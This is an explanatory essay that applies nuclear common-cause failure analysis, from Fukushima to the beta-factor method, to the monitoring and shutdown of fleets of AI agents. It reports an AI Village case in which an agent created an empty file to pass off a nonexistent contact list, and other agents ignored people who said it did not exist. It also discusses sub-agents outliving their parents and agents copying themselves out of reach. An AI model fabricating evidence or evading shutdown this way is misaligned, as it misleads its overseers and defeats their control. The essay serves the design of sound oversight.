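The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors and 13 emergency diesel generators, two for each of Units 1 to 5 and three for Unit 6. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat, so the cooling pumps needed power. The *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, reports that the generators started as intended and cooling continued.

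The tsunami arrived less than an hour after the earthquake. *Factors of the Accident*, by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, reports that the flood reached a height of 14 to 15 metres, where the ground was about 10 metres high. The ministry says water reached generators, switchboards and pumps, and every unit except Unit 6 lost all AC power.

A generator is useful only if its cooling and its switchgear, which connects it to the equipment that needs power, also work. Ten of the 13 generators used seawater for cooling, and TEPCO gives the height of their pumps as only 4 metres. The other three were air-cooled, so they did not need those pumps. This diversity did not help Unit 2. Its air-cooled generator stood on the ground floor of another building, but the flood disabled the switchgear in the basement.

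Criterion 5 would not have caught this weakness, even if it had applied in Japan. Each reactor had its own generators, but they shared a low site beside the sea. The US rules cover floods separately, under Criterion 2 of *Appendix A to Part 50*, which deals with protection against natural phenomena. A company that lists only the software its agents share could miss a similar risk. For example, forty agents on separate servers can still fail together if all the servers install the same faulty update at 2 a.m.

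The surviving generator was the air-cooled one at Unit 6. It was meant for one reactor, but workers also connected it to Unit 5. Neither reactor suffered major damage, whereas fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3. TEPCO also credits working batteries and power trucks for the outcome at Units 5 and 6. Both reactors were already shut down for inspection, which gave the workers more time, and both stood on ground three metres higher than the other four.

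A ban on any connection between reactors would therefore have made Unit 5 less safe. But an electrical fault can travel along a permanent connection. NRC rules require that an alternate power source be connectable to the plant's power systems but not normally connected to them, and that the potential for both to fail from one cause be as small as possible. A company could likewise keep its reviewers' emergency login separate from their everyday login, and use it only when the everyday login fails.

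### One control room for twelve reactors

Reactors can also share operators. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant in which one control room runs up to 12 small reactors, called modules. In its rule for the design, the NRC counts each module, with the equipment it needs to generate electricity, as a separate nuclear power unit, so Criterion 5 applies to whatever the modules share.

The NRC's standard staffing table does not cover more than two reactors in one control room, so NuScale had to justify its own staffing numbers. The NRC first accepted a minimum of six licensed operators for the 12 reactor modules, and in 2021 it accepted a plan for three. NuScale supported its plans with tests in a simulated control room, where crews handled demanding events in several modules at once. The tests measured whether the crews finished essential tasks in time and kept track of the plant's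 condition, and how heavy their workload was.

Three people can look after 12 reactors largely because NuScale designed the reactors to shut down and cool themselves, without operators or outside power, in the accidents the design has to cover. Similarly, an AI agent that can wait safely needs less of a reviewer's time. A coding agent in a test environment can wait for hours, but a robotaxi that waits at a dark intersection may block an ambulance.

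The software company could test its three reviewers in the same way. It could simulate a day when all ten refund agents go wrong at once, on top of the usual 60 or so false alarms, and count the bad refunds that go out before someone stops the agents. The reviewers should not know the date in advance, because they will probably do better if they expect an emergency than they would on an ordinary day.

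### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate how often redundant equipment will fail together. The simplest way is the beta-factor method. It assumes that a fraction β (beta) of a component's failures come from causes that disable all its copies, while the rest happen independently. If each of three components fails with probability *p*, then:

**P(all three fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³**

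Suppose three monitors each miss 1% of harmful actions and β is 0.1. The common-cause term is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. The independent term is (0.9 × 0.01)³, which is less than one in a million. Common causes therefore account for nearly all the harmful actions that all three monitors miss. An engineer who assumed independence would have predicted that all three would miss one harmful action in a million, instead of about 1,000 in a million.

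| Monitors | Misses per million harmful actions if independent | With β = 0.01 | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 198 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |

With β at 0.1, the second monitor removes 89% of the misses, the third removes another 80 misses per million, and the fourth removes almost none. Two monitors with a β of 0.01 miss less than any number of monitors with a β of 0.1. After the second monitor, the company should spend its money on making the monitors less alike.

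For two monitors with these miss rates, a β of 0.1 means an error correlation of about 0.1. This may be too low for language models, since Chen found a correlation of 0.38 between model families on hard exam questions.

Real common causes often disable only some copies of a component, but the method assumes they disable all or none. A more detailed version adds γ (gamma), the share of a component's common-cause failures that hit a third copy as well as a second. If γ is 0.5, all three monitors miss about 510 harmful actions per million, roughly half as many as the simple method predicts. But if the company blocks an action only when at least two of the three monitors object, the simple method is too optimistic. It predicts about 1,240 misses per million, compared with 1,490 when γ is 0.5, because it leaves out shared faults that disable only two monitors, which are enough to let a harmful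 action through.

### Where β comes from

Engineers estimate β from records of past failures. Suppose that of 200 failed pumps, 180 failed alone and the other 20 failed in ten events that each disabled two pumps. The estimate of β is then 20/200, or 0.1. A single plant has too few such events for a good estimate, so the NRC collects records from many plants. When there are too few records, engineers score the design on a checklist. They ask, for instance, whether the copies are in different rooms and whether the same crew services them all on the same day.

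Both approaches depend on experience. An estimate based on past failures leaves out causes that have never occurred. Engineers could have learned little about a 14-metre flood at Fukushima from pump and generator faults recorded before 2011.

Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents. Reid and colleagues point out in their 2026 report that public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that have already become public. Companies find subtler failures internally and have reputational reasons not to disclose them. Even with a complete list of incidents, analysts could not estimate β without also knowing how many agents failed alone and whether the monitors were working at the time.

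A second obstacle is that models change quickly. A plant may run the same type of pump for decades, so old failures are still informative, but a company may replace its agents' model within months. The β from last year's models may therefore be wrong for this year's. Reid and colleagues advised in 2025 that any agent needs retesting after a software update.

A company can measure part of β itself by planting harmful actions. But with a miss rate of 1% and a β of 0.1, it would need to plant about 10,000 of them to see ten that all three monitors missed. It would also learn only about the kinds of fault it had thought to test for, so it might not discover, for example, that all three monitors depend on a password that expires in March.

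### Six ways for a group of agents to fail

Even without data on failure rates, a company can look for how failures could happen. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has published two guides to doing this. The 2025 guide, by Reid and colleagues, covers agents that one organisation controls and describes six failure modes, each with hypothetical cases.

| Failure mode | What happens | Hypothetical case |
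|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error becomes the next agent's input | A factory buys materials for ten times its real orders |
| Communication failure | Agents understand the same words differently | One agent calls a fragile substation "stable", another announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on similar models share a blind spot | Five fraud detectors miss the same scheme |
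| Conformity bias | Agents adopt and reinforce a mistaken view | A panel follows one agent's enthusiasm for social media and ignores trade shows |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what others know or will do | One agent orders a mass of games consoles while another raises the price by 250% |
| Mixed-motive dynamics | Agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense | Agents for different departments settle on a deadline that suits none of them |

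Monoculture collapse is the closest of the six to the common-cause failures that β describes, because only it can happen without contact between the agents. The other five arise from how agents interact, so you would not find them by listing shared equipment. In the games-console case, the company would still end up with a warehouse full of unsold consoles even if each agent had its own model, server and login.

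Reid and colleagues would look for a monoculture by first asking whether the agents have the same base model and similar training data and prompts. They would then give all the agents the same cases, including new kinds of fraud, and measure how similar the answers are. They warn that agents can express the same idea in different words, which makes them look more diverse than they are.

For cascades, they suggest putting a known error into a simulation and measuring its total cost. In the factory case, testers would enter the inflated sales figure and add up the unnecessary materials, overtime and transport. They would also measure how long a manager takes to trace the losses back to that figure, because a delay of a week would mean the company has a problem with oversight as well as with its forecasting agent.

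### When other organisations' agents join in

The 2026 report for the Australian government extends this to agents from different organisations. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers, according to the least governance shared by all the interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. In an open environment, there is no common authority, and an agent may have no reliable information about the agents it interacts with.

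A company in the singular tier can list every model it uses. In a marketplace, it learns which models the other agents use only if the rules require disclosure. In an open environment, it cannot verify which models they use. Shared models therefore become harder to find as the number of agents that might share them grows.

A company can also leave the singular tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that this happens when a customer contacts the company's agent through an AI browser or personal agent. The ten ticket agents may already be in this position. Reid and colleagues also describe how many consumers' agents could react to the same price change at once without any coordination. If customers' agents all requested refunds because of one news report, the company's reviewers would face a surge much like Waymo's, from a cause outside the company's control.

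### Oversight that fails quietly

Reid and colleagues define an oversight failure as a breakdown in monitoring, checking or intervening that lets harm proceed even though someone is nominally responsible for catching it. Among an organisation's own agents, they attribute these failures mainly to overloaded reviewers and reasoning scattered across several logs.

Overloaded reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge the agents' work, so Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people. To test whether the logs are understandable, they would ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished piece of work and where someone could have intervened. Planted faults do not test this, since a reviewer may recognise a bad refund without being able to tell which agent caused it.

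Reid and colleagues also recommend using different models, especially when one checks the others, but they describe a case where this did not help. In mid-2025, agents running on models from several companies were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment. OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name in a folder the agents shared.

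The other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for it over four days, each spending more than eight hours, while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The agents ran on different models but shared a folder. A label showing who had created the file and from what source would have been more useful than adding a fifth model. This is only one case, and Reid and colleagues still regard a mix of models as a limited barrier.

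### Stopping agents that start other agents

Reid and colleagues' three controls on sub-agents that outlive their parent fail in different circumstances. Recursive shutdown, in which the parent passes its stop signal on to its sub-agents, works for an orderly stop but fails if the parent's server crashes, because the parent can't send the signal.

A limit on lifespan does not need a signal, because each sub-agent stops when its time runs out. But if a sub-agent with a 30-minute limit can start a successor in its 29th minute, and the successor gets a fresh 30 minutes, the chain can continue forever. A successor should therefore get only the time its parent had left.

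A cap on the number of agents limits the damage in the meantime. Suppose every agent starts two more every ten minutes. One agent becomes three after ten minutes, 27 after half an hour and 729 after an hour. A cap of 20 would stop this growth within the first half hour.

None of these controls work on an agent that has copied itself to computers outside the company's control. Reid and colleagues say that in an open environment, no one could then force the agent to shut down. The company can reduce this risk beforehand by limiting what its agents can spend on computing and by using models that are not capable enough to copy themselves this way.

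### One table for forty agents

The software company can now examine its own fleet for shared causes of failure. Ten of its agents issue refunds, ten release code to customers and twenty work in a test environment. The company has four checks on them: the monitoring model, a program that compares refunds with orders, the reviewers' dashboard and a stop switch. The agents run on two models in two cloud regions, but this may not prevent a single fault from affecting more than half of them.

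In the table, "yes" means that a fault in the component could disable or mislead that group or check.

| Shared component | Refund agents (10) | Release agents (10) | Test agents (20) | Monitoring model | Refund check | Dashboard | Stop switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | 20 agents, 1 check |
| Model B | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | 20 agents, no checks |
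| East region | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | 20 agents, 3 checks |
| West region | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | 20 agents, 1 check |
| Login service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 agents, 4 checks |
| Order database | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | 10 agents, 1 check |
| Refund policy | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | 10 agents, 2 checks |

The login service is the worst single point of failure because all forty agents and all four checks depend on it. Switching the monitor from model A to model B would protect it from faults in model A, but not from a failure of the login service.

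This arrangement fails the test in Criterion 5. If a thief stole a refund agent's password, the company might want to shut down the login service. That would also lock reviewers out of the dashboard and the stop switch, so they could not stop the other agents in an orderly way.

An outage could be just as bad. Suppose agents stay logged in for 12 hours and reviewers for one, and everyone logged in just before the login service failed. In a four-hour outage, the agents would take about 750 actions in the three hours after the reviewers lost access. If the agents' sessions were shorter than the reviewers', the outage would stop the agents first.

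We can also use the table to estimate β. Three of the checks can catch a bad refund: the monitoring model, the refund check and the dashboard. Suppose each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the login service and the East region are each down 0.05% of the time, or about 4.4 hours. Either outage disables all three checks, so they are all down together for nearly nine hours a year. That is a tenth of each check's downtime, so β is 0.1.

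For half of that time, the East region is down and the refund agents have stopped too. The danger is in the 4.4 hours without a login service, when agents that are still logged in can issue refunds with no working check. A fourth check behind the same login would not shorten this time. A separate login for the dashboard would cut it to about three minutes a year, if the new login is independent of the old one. It would not be independent if it sent its security codes to an email account that staff open with the old login.

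The company should also record, for each row, whether the agents would stop or carry on after a failure, because the number of agents and checks affected does not measure harm. An outage in the East region affects more agents than a badly worded refund policy, but it mostly causes delay. Under a badly worded policy, the refund agents keep paying out, and the monitoring model and the refund check approve the payments.

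The 2025 guide adds questions that the company cannot answer from the table, such as whether the release agents accept the test agents' results without checking them. The 2026 report adds the customers' own agents, which belong in the table even though the company does not control them.

The table also lists only known connections, and cloud regions can have hidden ones. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults deliberately, such as missing sub-agents, delayed answers and corrupted results, and measuring whether the system stops them from spreading. The company could start by switching off the login service in a copy of its system. It should repeat the test whenever it adds a shared component, and whoever proposes the addition should have to show that the stop switch still works without that component.
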